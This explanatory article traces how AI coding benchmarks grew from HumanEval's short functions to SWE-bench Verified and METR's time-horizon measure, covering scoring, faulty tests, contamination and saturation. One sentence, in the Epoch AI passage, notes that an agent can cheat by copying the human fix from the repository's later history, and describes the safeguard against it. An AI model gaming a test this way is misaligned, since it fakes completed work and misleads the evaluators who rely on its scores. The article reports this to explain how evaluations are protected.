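# How the tasks in AI coding benchmarks grew from short bug fixes to projects of days and weeks

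## What coding benchmarks measure and what makes a task hard

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. AI companies and independent researchers use benchmarks to compare AI systems, and test new systems as they come out. Programming suits this kind of testing because a computer can do much of the scoring by running the finished code and checking whether it behaves as it should.

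*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written problems that each call for one short Python function. By 2024 the standard test was SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports and feature requests, most of which would take an engineer less than an hour. The hardest benchmarks of 2026 contain projects that would take a person days, weeks or, by some estimates, months.

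### How an agent attempts a task

A software project keeps its code in a repository, which stores the files and the history of every change to them. Users report bugs or ask for new features in notes called issues. To propose a change, a programmer prepares a patch (a list of lines to remove and add) and submits it to the project's maintainers as a pull request, which they accept or reject. Most projects also have automatic tests, small programs that run a piece of the code and compare the result with the expected one.

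*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) builds its tasks from pull requests that maintainers had already accepted. It restores each repository to its state before the fix and gives an AI system the old code and the text of the issue. The system sees neither the human programmer's patch, which serves as the reference solution, nor the tests that decide its score. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The others already pass and are run again to check that the fix hasn't broken something else. A solution earns credit only if it passes all the tests.

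The systems that attempt such tasks today are agents, which are AI models that work in steps, running commands and editing files until they submit a result. A model only reads and writes text, so it needs a program around it, called a scaffold or harness, to carry out its commands and return the output. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) describes an early scaffold. At each step, the model writes a short thought and one command, and the scaffold runs the command and returns the output for the model to use in the next step. In a typical run on a bug report, the model might first search for a function that the issue mentions. It then views the file 100 lines at a time and replaces a few lines. A syntax checker rejects the edit if the new code is malformed. The model then runs the program to check whether the fault is gone, and submits its result.

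Models read and write in tokens, units of text about the size of a short word. Companies charge by the token, so a token count measures both the length of a run and its cost. Each run has a limit. Yang and colleagues allowed $4 per task, and when a run reached that limit, they counted whatever edits the model had made as its answer.

The scaffold can substantially change a model's score. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo on the same 300 tasks with two setups, and it scored 11% with a plain command line and 18% with their own scaffold. A benchmark score therefore measures, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* puts it, "the harness [scaffold] and the model working together".

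Luck matters too, since an agent can pass a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday. The usual score is the solve rate, the share of runs that pass when each attempt counts once, also known as pass@1. The more forgiving pass@k counts a task as solved if any of *k* attempts passes. If an agent makes *n* runs at a task and *c* of them pass, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the chance that *k* runs picked at random are all failures. With *k* = 1 the formula reduces to *c*/*n*. The choice of *k* can change the picture completely: Codex, the OpenAI model for which Chen, Tworek and colleagues built HumanEval, solved 28.8% of the problems with one try at each and 70.2% with a hundred.

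### Six ways for a task to be hard

The following two tasks are invented. In the first, a calendar program sends some users their reminders a day late a couple of times a year, and nobody knows why. An engineer spends most of a day reproducing the fault and tracing it through the code, then edits one line that handles clock changes. In the second, a program has to read forty more file formats. The engineer has a table listing every field of every format and a working reader for one of them to copy from. Writing the 3,000 lines of code, nearly all routine, takes a day, and a script checks all of it against sample files in seconds.

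| Sense of "hard" | The calendar bug | The forty file readers |
|---|---|---|
| Human completion time | About a day | About a day |
| Size of the change | 1 line in 1 file | 3,000 lines in 40 files |
| Length of the agent's run | Unpredictable; mostly reading and experiments | Long but predictable; mostly writing |
| Dependent steps | Many: each experiment builds on the last | Few: no reader needs another |
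| Vagueness of the instructions | A symptom, with no hint of the cause | Every field spelled out |
| Share of AI runs that fail | Probably high | Probably low |

Human completion time is how long a skilled person takes to do a task without AI. People outside the field can understand it, and it is the basis of the time horizon, which expresses an AI model's ability as a length of human work. But benchmark makers often estimate the time instead of measuring it.

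The size of the change is much easier to measure, because anyone can count lines, and on average it tracks human time fairly well. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, looked at 500 SWE-bench tasks that engineers had vetted and rated for how long they would take to fix. Fixes rated at under 15 minutes changed 5 lines on average, those rated at 15 minutes to an hour changed 14, and those rated at one to four hours changed 50. But *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026) examined agents' runs on the same tasks and found that reading, analysis and testing all grew along with the edits, so data of this kind cannot separate how hard it is to write a change from how hard it is to work out what to change.

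The length of an agent's run is a poor counterpart to human hours, because a long run may mean either that the task is big or that the agent is lost. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared agents' token use on the 500 tasks with the engineers' ratings. Use rose somewhat with the rating, but the groups overlapped across the whole range. Repeated runs at one task can differ up to thirtyfold, according to measurements summarised in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026). Failed attempts also use more tokens than successful ones, according to research reviewed in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), and the extra tokens go on rereading files and repeated retries.

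Steps are dependent when each one relies on the one before. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a single mistake ruins the result. It will succeed about 90% of the time over 10 steps, but only about 37% of the time over 100. Real agents may do better, since error messages and tests let them catch and fix many of their mistakes. The calculation only illustrates why long chains of steps are a separate source of difficulty. Dependent steps are also hard to count because the finished patch doesn't show them.

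*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of vague instructions on 381 benchmark tasks. It kept the code and reference solutions unchanged but cut the long, formal issue text down to the short, casual requests that developers type to coding agents. The solve rates of seven models fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points. A plain statement of the desired behaviour raised the solve rate on bug fixes by about 8 points, while tone made little difference and steps to reproduce the bug had no measurable effect. Part of the drop may come from the marking, because an agent that has to guess what the user wants can guess sensibly and still fail tests written for the fuller request. Agents can get through a great deal of work when the instructions are exact. Tom Adamczewski, a research engineer at Epoch AI, describes a task in which AI systems rebuilt a program of about 16,000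 lines from its documentation and a running copy. He guesses that an engineer would need several weeks for it, and calls the guess "extremely speculative".

The remaining measure of difficulty is the share of AI runs that fail, which is what most people mean when they call a benchmark hard. This share can vary widely between problems of similar size, even tiny ones. Chen, Tworek and colleagues show two HumanEval problems that each have a one-line solution. Codex passed one 90% of the time (add one to every number in a list) and the other 17% of the time (add up the odd numbers in even positions).

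Failure share is a flawed measure of difficulty because it depends on which agents attempt the task, and it falls as they improve even though the task stays the same. It also makes broken tasks look hard. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 SWE-bench tasks that one of the company's models did not solve consistently over 64 runs. OpenAI's engineers found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that the issue never mentioned. Anthropic now advises that if a strong model fails a task on every one of many tries, the most likely explanation is a fault in the task.

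### Three claims about progress

The claims that benchmark tasks got harder, that AI got better at fixed tasks, and that AI got better at real work are easy to confuse, but each needs separate evidence.

The claim that benchmark tasks got harder is about what people put in the tests. It could be true even if AI had made no progress, since anyone can write a task that would take a year. Checking it requires comparing the tasks themselves by human hours, lines of code, or another measure that does not depend on how AI systems perform.

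Showing that AI has improved requires comparing results on the same tasks with the same scoring, and preferably with the same scaffold and budget. An agent can score 80% on last year's benchmark and 30% on this year's without having got worse, if this year's is harder. Middling scores on a series of new benchmarks can therefore hide very fast improvement.

Most people care about whether a model is better at real work, which no benchmark score can establish alone. Kim and colleagues compared the SWE-bench tasks with 718 requests that developers had typed to coding agents. They found that 88% of the real requests stated the problem and little or nothing else, compared with 7% of the benchmark tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on the 500 vetted SWE-bench tasks because, it said, further gains no longer reflected meaningful improvement in real software development.

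Even staff at Epoch AI disagree about how much to infer from a good score. Greg Burnham, who leads its benchmarking team, holds that the only safe conclusion is that the system can do tasks like those in the benchmark, and that people are disappointed because they expected more. Adamczewski partly agrees but points to the track record. If told in 2020 how well AI would come to answer graduate-level science questions, the engineer would have predicted far larger effects on the economy than followed. On this view, some aspect of long, messy work may be hard to capture in a test. Burnham's rule is safer to reason with, but it doesn't specify which tasks count as "like those in the benchmark", and most of the disagreement is about that.

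### Why benchmarks wear out

Benchmark makers keep writing new tasks for two main reasons. One is saturation, when the best systems score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the gap's statistical uncertainty to get *R*, then computing exp(−*R*²). The result is close to 1 when the leaders are indistinguishable and close to 0 when they are far apart. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, it would be about 0.9 if the top five scores ranged from 77% to 81%, and about 0.1 if they ranged from 60% to 80%.

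By this index, 29 of the 60 language-model benchmarks in their study were highly saturated. The exact count deserves some caution because the formula treats 500 tasks as about 22, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number instead, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five bands, though the ranking hardly changed. Their more useful finding is that older benchmarks and those with fewer tasks are more likely to be saturated. They also report that secret test sets gave no protection, but they had only four to examine.

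A saturated benchmark still shows that AI can now do its tasks, provided the tasks were sound. But it is no longer much use for telling whether a new model is better than the previous one. Anthropic adds that large improvements can look small near the top of the scale, because only the hardest tasks remain unsolved.

The other reason is contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes a benchmark's tasks or answers. OpenAI compares it to showing students an exam beforehand, since they may not memorise the answers but will do better than students who never saw it. The risk is high for tasks from public repositories because developers train models on those repositories. In one case, the hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only` that was not requested in the issue. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved the task, and its written reasoning included the setting as a detail from the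 project's later releases.

The best-controlled evidence comes from Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, and reordered and rewrote parts of the code, all without changing what the programs did. Solve rates on the 500 vetted SWE-bench tasks dropped by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points across four models. To test whether the altered code was simply harder to work in, they made the same kinds of changes to tasks that were newer than the models. Solve rates on those tasks held up, although the runs grew longer. This suggests that familiarity with the original tasks accounted for part of the models' scores.

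Writing tasks by hand helps keep their solutions out of training data for a while. Chen, Tworek and colleagues wrote the HumanEval problems themselves because the public code in their training data already contained solutions to many existing problems, but they then published the new ones. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that five years later, a new model from the Chinese company Baidu answered one HumanEval problem and then recited others it had not been shown, along with their reference solutions and even a misspelling of "example". It reproduced 96% of the set this way. The model scored 100% on the benchmark, but under 4% when every recited problem was marked wrong. That correction is harsh, since the model might have solved some of those problems without relying on memory, but the 100% score is not usable evidence of its coding ability.

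Memorization can affect larger tasks too. *E2E-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark in which agents build whole codebases from a specification. Three Claude models each had between 24 and 30 tasks, out of 186, where more than half of the short sequences in the generated code also appeared in the original project. Eight other models did not exceed half on any task. Some overlap is expected because routine code tends to look alike, but that would not explain such a wide difference between models.

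*SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that developers now screen for tasks that a model seems to remember. Some benchmark makers have gone back to writing original tasks. DeepSWE, released by the start of June 2026, has 113 tasks that its makers wrote from scratch, according to *TestJack* (2026). *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found that by November, small changes to 89 of those tasks lowered one model's solve rate from 75.8% to 62.5% and another's from 83.8% to 68.0%. Leaked answers could explain these drops, but so could tuning on tasks that developers wrote to resemble the benchmark's, and the altered tasks may be somewhat harder.

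## SWE-bench and SWE-bench Verified, the baseline of 2024

A team from Princeton University and the University of Chicago released SWE-bench in October 2023, and the best model they tested solved 2% of its tasks. By September 2026, the top score on the benchmark's standard version was 97%. But most tasks in that version are small, many have faulty tests, and models have memorised some of the answers, so the two percentages alone are a poor measure of how hard the solved tasks are.

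### From pull requests to tasks

Jimenez and colleagues wanted real programming work that a computer could mark. They collected about 93,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects, including the web framework Django, the charting library Matplotlib and the algebra system SymPy. They kept the 11,407 that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests for each one before and after applying the human programmer's fix, and discarded those where the code would not install or no test went from failing to passing. The remaining 2,294, about one in forty of the pull requests collected, became SWE-bench.

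The median task has one fail-to-pass test, so a single test usually decides whether the bug counts as fixed. It also has 51 pass-to-pass tests, which check that nothing else broke. All of these tests come from the test files that the human programmer edited, so a patch can break a distant part of the project and still earn full credit. Brand and Denain cite research that found such patches by running the projects' complete test suites.

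The average codebase has 438,000 lines in about 3,000 files, while the median reference solution changes around 15 lines inside one function. The mean is higher, at 32.8 lines in 1.7 files, because a few solutions are very large (the largest changes 5,888 lines). Brand and Denain attribute the small size of most solutions partly to the selection rules, since accepted pull requests that include tests tend to fix small, isolated bugs.

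The first scores came from models working without tools. A keyword search picked files from the repository until they filled the space available in the prompt, and the model then had to write its patch in one attempt, without running any code. Anthropic's Claude 2 did best, solving 1.96% of the tasks, while ChatGPT-3.5 solved 0.17%. More than half of Claude 2's patches could not be applied to the code.

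Part of the trouble was the search, which found none of the necessary files in almost half the tasks with room for 27,000 tokens. When Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 the files that the human had edited, its score rose to 4.8%. Cutting those files down to the lines around the human's edits raised it to 5.9%. The model still failed 94% of the time with the location provided, so its main weakness was writing the fix, at least in a single attempt with no chance to test it.

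### A two-line fix in Django

The task django__django-11451 is an example of a small SWE-bench problem. It comes from pull request 11451 to Django, which programmers use to build websites. Augustin reported the problem to the project in June 2019, under the title *ModelBackend.authenticate() shouldn't make a database query when username is None*.

A Django site can check logins in several ways, and the code for each way is called a backend. The standard one, ModelBackend, compares a username and password with the site's database. Simplified a little, its `authenticate` function does the following:

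1. If it has received no value called `username`, it looks for one under whatever name the site uses instead, such as `email`.
2. It asks the database for the user with that name.
3. If no such user exists, it scrambles the password anyway, using the same deliberately slow calculation that it would use for a real user. Otherwise an attacker could tell from the response time which accounts exist.

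A visitor may log in through some other backend that needs neither a username nor a password. ModelBackend can still receive the request, with both values missing. It then searches the database for a user whose name is empty and runs the slow calculation for nothing. Nobody gets in who shouldn't, but the site wastes time on every such login. Augustin noticed the pointless query while writing tests for another login package, and suggested a shortcut:

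```python
if username is None or password is None:
    return
```

In Python, `None` stands for a missing value, so the function now stops as soon as it finds either one missing. The reference solution adds only these two lines between steps 1 and 2.

An agent has to open `django/contrib/auth/backends.py`, find the function named in the report's title, and add code that works. When it submits, the scoring program installs the updated test file and runs it.

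The fail-to-pass test tries to log in with no details, then with only a username, then with only a password. None of these attempts may trigger a database query or a password calculation. The old code fails because it queries the database in all three cases. With the two lines in place, it makes no queries and the test passes. Later releases still contain the test, and there is a copy in Debian's *test_auth_backends.py*.

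An older test in the same file shows why the pass-to-pass tests matter. It logs in a user on a site where people identify themselves by email address. There, `username` is empty until step 1 fills it in. If an agent put the two lines at the top of the function, before step 1, the new test would still pass, but the site would reject every user who logs in by email. The older test would then fail, and the agent would get no credit.

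The bug report already contains the fix, so all that remains is to decide where to put it. Some researchers call this a "solution leak" and argue that it makes the benchmark unrealistically easy. Brand and Denain disagree, because people who report bugs to open-source projects often suggest a fix, and many projects ask them to. They are right that such reports are realistic, but including the fix still makes the task easier.

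### How OpenAI selected the Verified tasks

By August 2024 the best agents on the public leaderboard solved 20% of SWE-bench, and OpenAI suspected that the benchmark understated their ability. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company hired 93 Python developers to review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers separately graded each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and on how likely the tests were to reject a correct solution. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale.

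One rejected task came from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had noticed that a function accepted a setting called `copy` but ignored it, and asked whether this was a mistake. The maintainers decided to phase the setting out, so the hidden test required a deprecation warning in the exact words they had agreed on in the pull request discussion. An agent that read only the issue would reasonably have made the setting work, and would have failed the test.

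The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. Altogether, 68.3% failed the review, which left about 540 tasks. OpenAI picked 500 of them for the new set. It admits that removing a task whenever one reviewer objected probably discarded some good ones.

The review removed a larger share of long tasks than short ones. The developers also estimated how long each fix would take, and they put 22% of the 1,699 tasks, or about 377, at more than an hour. OpenAI kept as many of these as it could and filled the remaining places with randomly chosen shorter tasks. Even so, only 45 of the long tasks were kept, about 12%, compared with roughly 37% of the short ones. A likely reason is that issues requiring bigger changes leave out more details and come with more tests, so reviewers have more to object to.

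GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading public model, scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified with the same scaffold. To check whether an easier mix of tasks alone explained the rise, OpenAI compared scores within each band of estimated completion time. Scores rose there too, most clearly in the two shortest bands, as one would expect if the review had removed impossible tasks from every band.

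### The reviewers' time estimates

The reviewers estimated that 194 of the 500 tasks would take under 15 minutes, 261 would take 15 minutes to an hour, 42 would take one to four hours, and 3 would take more than four hours. That puts 455 tasks, or 91%, at less than an hour. These counts come from *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a results page by Vals AI, a company that tests AI models. OpenAI's own announcement lists 196 tasks in the shortest band.

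These figures are estimates, and nobody timed an engineer on the whole set. The reviewers judged how long a developer would need to decide on a solution and write it, assuming the developer could work it out at all. OpenAI expected a typical engineer to fail some of the tasks. The reviewers were experienced in Python but not necessarily experts in the projects, though OpenAI gave them time to get to know the code.

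METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, timed engineers as they fixed six of the tasks. Four of these had an estimate of under 15 minutes, and they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Brand and Denain, who report the figures, warn that six tasks are too few for a firm conclusion and that METR did not specify how well its engineers knew the projects. Someone new to a codebase might spend an hour finding a line that its maintainer could fix in ten minutes. If the other tasks run over their estimates in a similar way, the share that take an hour or less is lower than the estimated 91%, at least for engineers who are new to the code.

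The set is narrow in other ways too. According to Brand and Denain, Django supplies nearly half of the tasks and five projects supply over 80%. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. Bug fixes make up 87% of the tasks and new features only 9%.

### Scores from 33% to 97%

Scores rose from 33.2% for GPT-4o in August 2024 to 62.3% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 in early 2025, or 70.2% with a custom scaffold. Progress then slowed. OpenAI put the best reported score at 74.9% in the summer of 2025 and 80.9% six months later. TechInformed gives the 80.9% figure for Claude Opus 4.5. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* shows the same slowdown across nine of Anthropic's published results, with gains of 9 to 16 points for each early release and at most 3.7 points for later ones.

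By June 2026, scores on the benchmark had risen well past the apparent ceiling of a little over 80% seen in February. R&D World (2026) lists scores of 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, 95.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5, taken from the system cards that Anthropic publishes with new models. Vals AI then measured 97.0% for Claude Opus 5. It has since archived the benchmark as saturated and no longer runs new models on it.

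The companies did not all run the same test. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that OpenAI scored GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks and Anthropic scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, because the remaining tasks did not run reliably on their computers. Epoch AI uses 484. The missing tasks seem to matter little, since leaving out Epoch AI's 16 would move GPT-5 Mini's score by only a tenth of a point. The scaffold and token limits matter more. When Epoch AI upgraded both in February 2026, the same models scored significantly higher.

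An agent can also cheat simply by copying the human solution from the repository's history, which can include the later change that fixed the bug. To prevent this, Epoch AI deletes all history after the date of the issue and cuts off the internet.

Vals AI's results are easier to compare because it gives every model the same minimal scaffold, with a command line as the only tool. Vals AI also reports each model's results by time band. The table lists four of the 88 entries, from the oldest model to the newest.

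| Estimated human time | Tasks | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 84% | 88% | 93% | 98% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 65% | 75% | 88% | 97% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 26% | 40% | 74% | 90% |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | 33% | 0% | 67% | 100% |
| All tasks | 500 | 69.0% | 76.4% | 88.6% | 97.0% |

GPT-5 did far worse on the tasks with longer time estimates, so the reviewers' estimates did reflect some of what made tasks hard for AI. For Claude Opus 5, the differences between time bands have nearly disappeared. Most of the gain since Claude Opus 4.5 came from the two middle bands, where the solve rate rose from 75% to 97% in one and from 40% to 90% in the other. The time band in the bottom row has only three tasks, too few to support a conclusion.

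Scaffolds seem to matter less than they did. In 2024, GPT-4's score on a 300-task version of SWE-bench ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the scaffold. When Vals AI tested GPT-5.5 with three scaffolds, scores ranged from 76.2% to 82.6%, and the minimal scaffold scored highest. Prices have also fallen. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 96.4% of the tasks at an average of 10 cents and about four minutes per task.

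### OpenAI's audit of February 2026

When scores stalled at around 80%, OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. It audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and if any of them flagged a problem, another team checked it. OpenAI found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

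The most common fault, in 49 tasks, was a test so narrow that it rejected correct solutions. In one task, a user complained that pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs, ignored type hints, the notes programmers use to indicate what type of value a variable holds. The human programmer who fixed this created a function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import that function by name. If an agent gives its function a different name, the test file fails to load, even if the agent's diagrams are correct.

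Jimenez and colleagues had tried to exclude this kind of task by dropping those whose tests crashed on a missing name before the fix. Three reviewers then checked this task for the Verified set. It passed both the filter and the review, which suggests that such faults are hard to spot without trying a different solution.

In another 26 tasks, the tests were too wide, covering work that the description never requested. One of these involves SymPy's function `nthroot_mod`, which looks for whole numbers whose *n*th power leaves a given remainder when divided by *p*. According to the issue, the function missed zero in cases where zero is a correct answer. The human programmer's pull request addressed three separate issues with this function, and its tests cover all three, but the task description includes only one. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described issue but failed the tests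 for the other two. The remaining seven tasks had other problems.

OpenAI found faults in 82 of the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks it audited, or 59.4%. It picked those tasks because o3, a strong model, kept failing them, which made faulty tasks more likely to be included, so the 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks are 16% of the full 500, but the true share could be higher because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. The tests for those 362 tasks do accept correct solutions, since o3 kept passing them, but some may also accept wrong ones.

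Brand and Denain had estimated in 2025 that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty. They examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five leading entries had solved, found 14 invalid, and extended that rate to the other tasks that were difficult for those entries. OpenAI's figure deserves more weight because it rests on more tasks and many more reviewers. However, whether a task is faulty is partly a matter of opinion, so a stricter or more lenient engineer would get a different total. For example, Brand and Denain counted one task as invalid because the issue described a problem with negative hours and the tests also checked negative minutes.

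OpenAI also looked for signs that models had memorised the answers. It gave GPT-5 the description, reference solution and tests for each of the 500 tasks and had it prompt three other models, with up to 15 turns to draw out memorised details. One AI model graded how much each response revealed, and another checked that GPT-5's prompts had not given the answer away. All three tested models reproduced details of some tasks.

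The three examples that OpenAI published vary in strength. In the clearest, Google's Gemini 3 Flash was given only a task's label, yet it described a bug in how Django checks usernames and reproduced the fix exactly, including the line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and some code from an astronomy library word for word, but those lines were in the old version, which any agent working on the task can read, and the fix deleted them. This shows that the model had memorized parts of the project, but it is weaker evidence that the model had memorized the fix.

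In the third example, the Django login task, GPT-5.2 received part of the issue's title and produced the condition about a missing username or password. OpenAI calls this "the exact gold patch", meaning the reference solution. The condition is identical, but GPT-5.2 put it at the top of the function, before the step that looks for an email address. That version would lock out users who log in by email and would fail the older test. The model may have learned the two lines from Augustin's public report rather than from the patch. Either way, they were in its training data, but recalling part of a solution does not guarantee passing the tests.

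OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model had memorised, and questioning models in this way cannot show how often they rely on memory in an ordinary run. Chen, Yang and colleagues came closer to measuring the effect by rewording issues and rearranging code. They found a drop of 6 to 14 points, which is large enough to matter near the top of the scale.

### Why a score near the top reveals little about difficulty

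A system could fail all 45 tasks estimated to take over an hour and still score 91%, so a score up to that level doesn't show that it can do more than short tasks. The results by time band show that the best models of 2026 do solve the longer tasks, but their total scores would be much the same if they didn't. Only three tasks are estimated to take more than four hours, so even a perfect score could not show whether an AI can handle a week of work.

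The faulty tasks make the last few points even harder to interpret. If the 82 that OpenAI identified were truly impossible, no system could score more than 83.6%. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82. Some of these passes may be legitimate. A good programmer might guess the name `get_annotation` from the style of the surrounding code, or fix the neighbouring faults in `nthroot_mod` without being asked, and o3 had presumably solved some of the 82 part of the time. Others may come from memorised solutions, which the score does not distinguish from legitimate ones. OpenAI counted 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved and that it considered almost impossible, including the one that required the `edit_only` setting.

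The remaining failures have little to do with long tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved all 45 tasks that reviewers had expected to take more than an hour. Its 18 failures were all on tasks expected to take less than an hour, and about six were in the shortest band, under 15 minutes. Since the model solved the longer tasks, faulty tests are a more natural explanation than a lack of ability, though nobody has published a check of those 18 tasks.

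The gaps between the leaders are also too small to rank them. Claude Opus 5 leads OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.8 points, or four tasks, on the Vals AI list. A score of 97% on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 0.8 points. A model could gain four tasks because it programs better or because it happens to guess the right function names.

A score in the high nineties still gives some information. Brand and Denain wrote in 2025, when the best systems were far from saturating the benchmark, that saturation would be strong evidence that AI can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects on its own. That has largely come true, though the projects are famous, the issues are clearer than most, and maintainers would reject some of the patches that pass. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a successor with larger changes,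 where it found fewer and milder cases of memorisation when it probed models, and no complete reference solution.

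## Measuring difficulty by how long a task takes a person

METR, the research organisation that timed engineers on six SWE-bench Verified tasks, has developed a measure of AI ability based entirely on how long tasks take people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on tasks that ranged from a second to many hours, and ran AI models on the same tasks. They then calculated each model's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. In March 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest time horizon, at 59 minutes. By November 2026 the best models were finishing tasks that take a person about a working week.

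Unlike a percentage score, a scale in hours has no upper limit, so METR can keep using it as long as it has tasks that the best models fail. The scale also covers a model as old as GPT-2, which could only do tasks that required writing a few words. The hard part is writing the longer tasks and finding out how long they take people.

### How METR decides how long a task is

The first suite had 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST, which covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, supplied 97 tasks that take people between one minute and about 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine learning research problems, each meant to take an expert about eight hours. METR wrote the other 66 tasks, which take between 1 and 30 seconds, short enough to test older models that fail anything longer.

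| Time for a person | Example from the first suite |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a fault in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a tool for testing trading strategies 30 times faster with custom code for graphics chips |

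METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the HCAST tasks. They worked in the same computing environment as the agents and earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. If three people take 1, 2 and 4 hours, the geometric mean is 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2 hours 20 minutes.

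RE-Bench instead fixes the time and lets the score vary. METR set the length of each task at eight hours and used the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours as the pass mark. METR had no valid successful attempt for 21 HCAST tasks, so its researchers estimated their length, partly from trial runs and similar tasks.

All these lengths apply to capable people who are new to the problem. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, compares these people to a new hire or a freelance contractor. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some issues from METR's own repositories, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain the code. AI agents did about as well on these issues as the contractors' times predicted, and worse than the maintainers' times predicted. If the same ratio holds elsewhere, a 12-hour task on METR's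 scale would take someone who knows the project well between 40 minutes and two and a half hours.

METR also excludes tasks that are long only because they contain many independent parts. It counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By that rule, the forty file readers in the earlier invented example, which take a day in total, would count as a task of about 12 minutes. The calendar bug would still count as a day-long task.

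### From pass rates to a time horizon

Each model attempted each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as either a pass or a fail. METR then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human completion time, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half whatever the value of β. METR picks the *h* and β that best fit each model's passes and failures. It gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks, so four versions of a crossword puzzle count as much as two unrelated tasks.

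Turning the formula round gives the length of task at which the model has any other chance of success:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and β is 1. For an 80% chance of success, 1/p − 1 is 0.25, so the 80% horizon is 0.25 × 12, or 3 hours. On a 40-hour task, the model's chance of success is 1 / (1 + 40/12), or 23%. The table compares this model with one that has the same 50% horizon but a flatter curve.

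| Length of task | Chance of success, β = 1 | Chance of success, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 82% |
| 3 hours | 80% | 70% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 23% | 33% |
| 160 hours | 7% | 17% |

The model with the flatter curve is less dependable, failing more of the short tasks but passing more of the long ones. This difference is not visible from a single horizon figure. In March 2026, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6.

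Each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by 2^β. The average slope β that METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports for the first suite gives a factor of about 1.8. METR also uses this factor to decide whether the method suits another benchmark. If it is below 1.28 for more than half of the models, METR considers the link between human time and success too weak for a time horizon to be meaningful.

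The time horizon measures task length by how long the tasks take a person, not by how long the AI runs. An agent that ran for a week without completing a task would not raise its time horizon. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, because they look up less and often write code in one go.

A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that a model is equally likely to pass or fail every task of that length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern across 26 models. If human time were all that mattered, a model's repeated runs at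 a task should all have had the same result about 60% of the time, but they did 83% of the time. So a task's difficulty for AI depends on much more than how long it takes a person.

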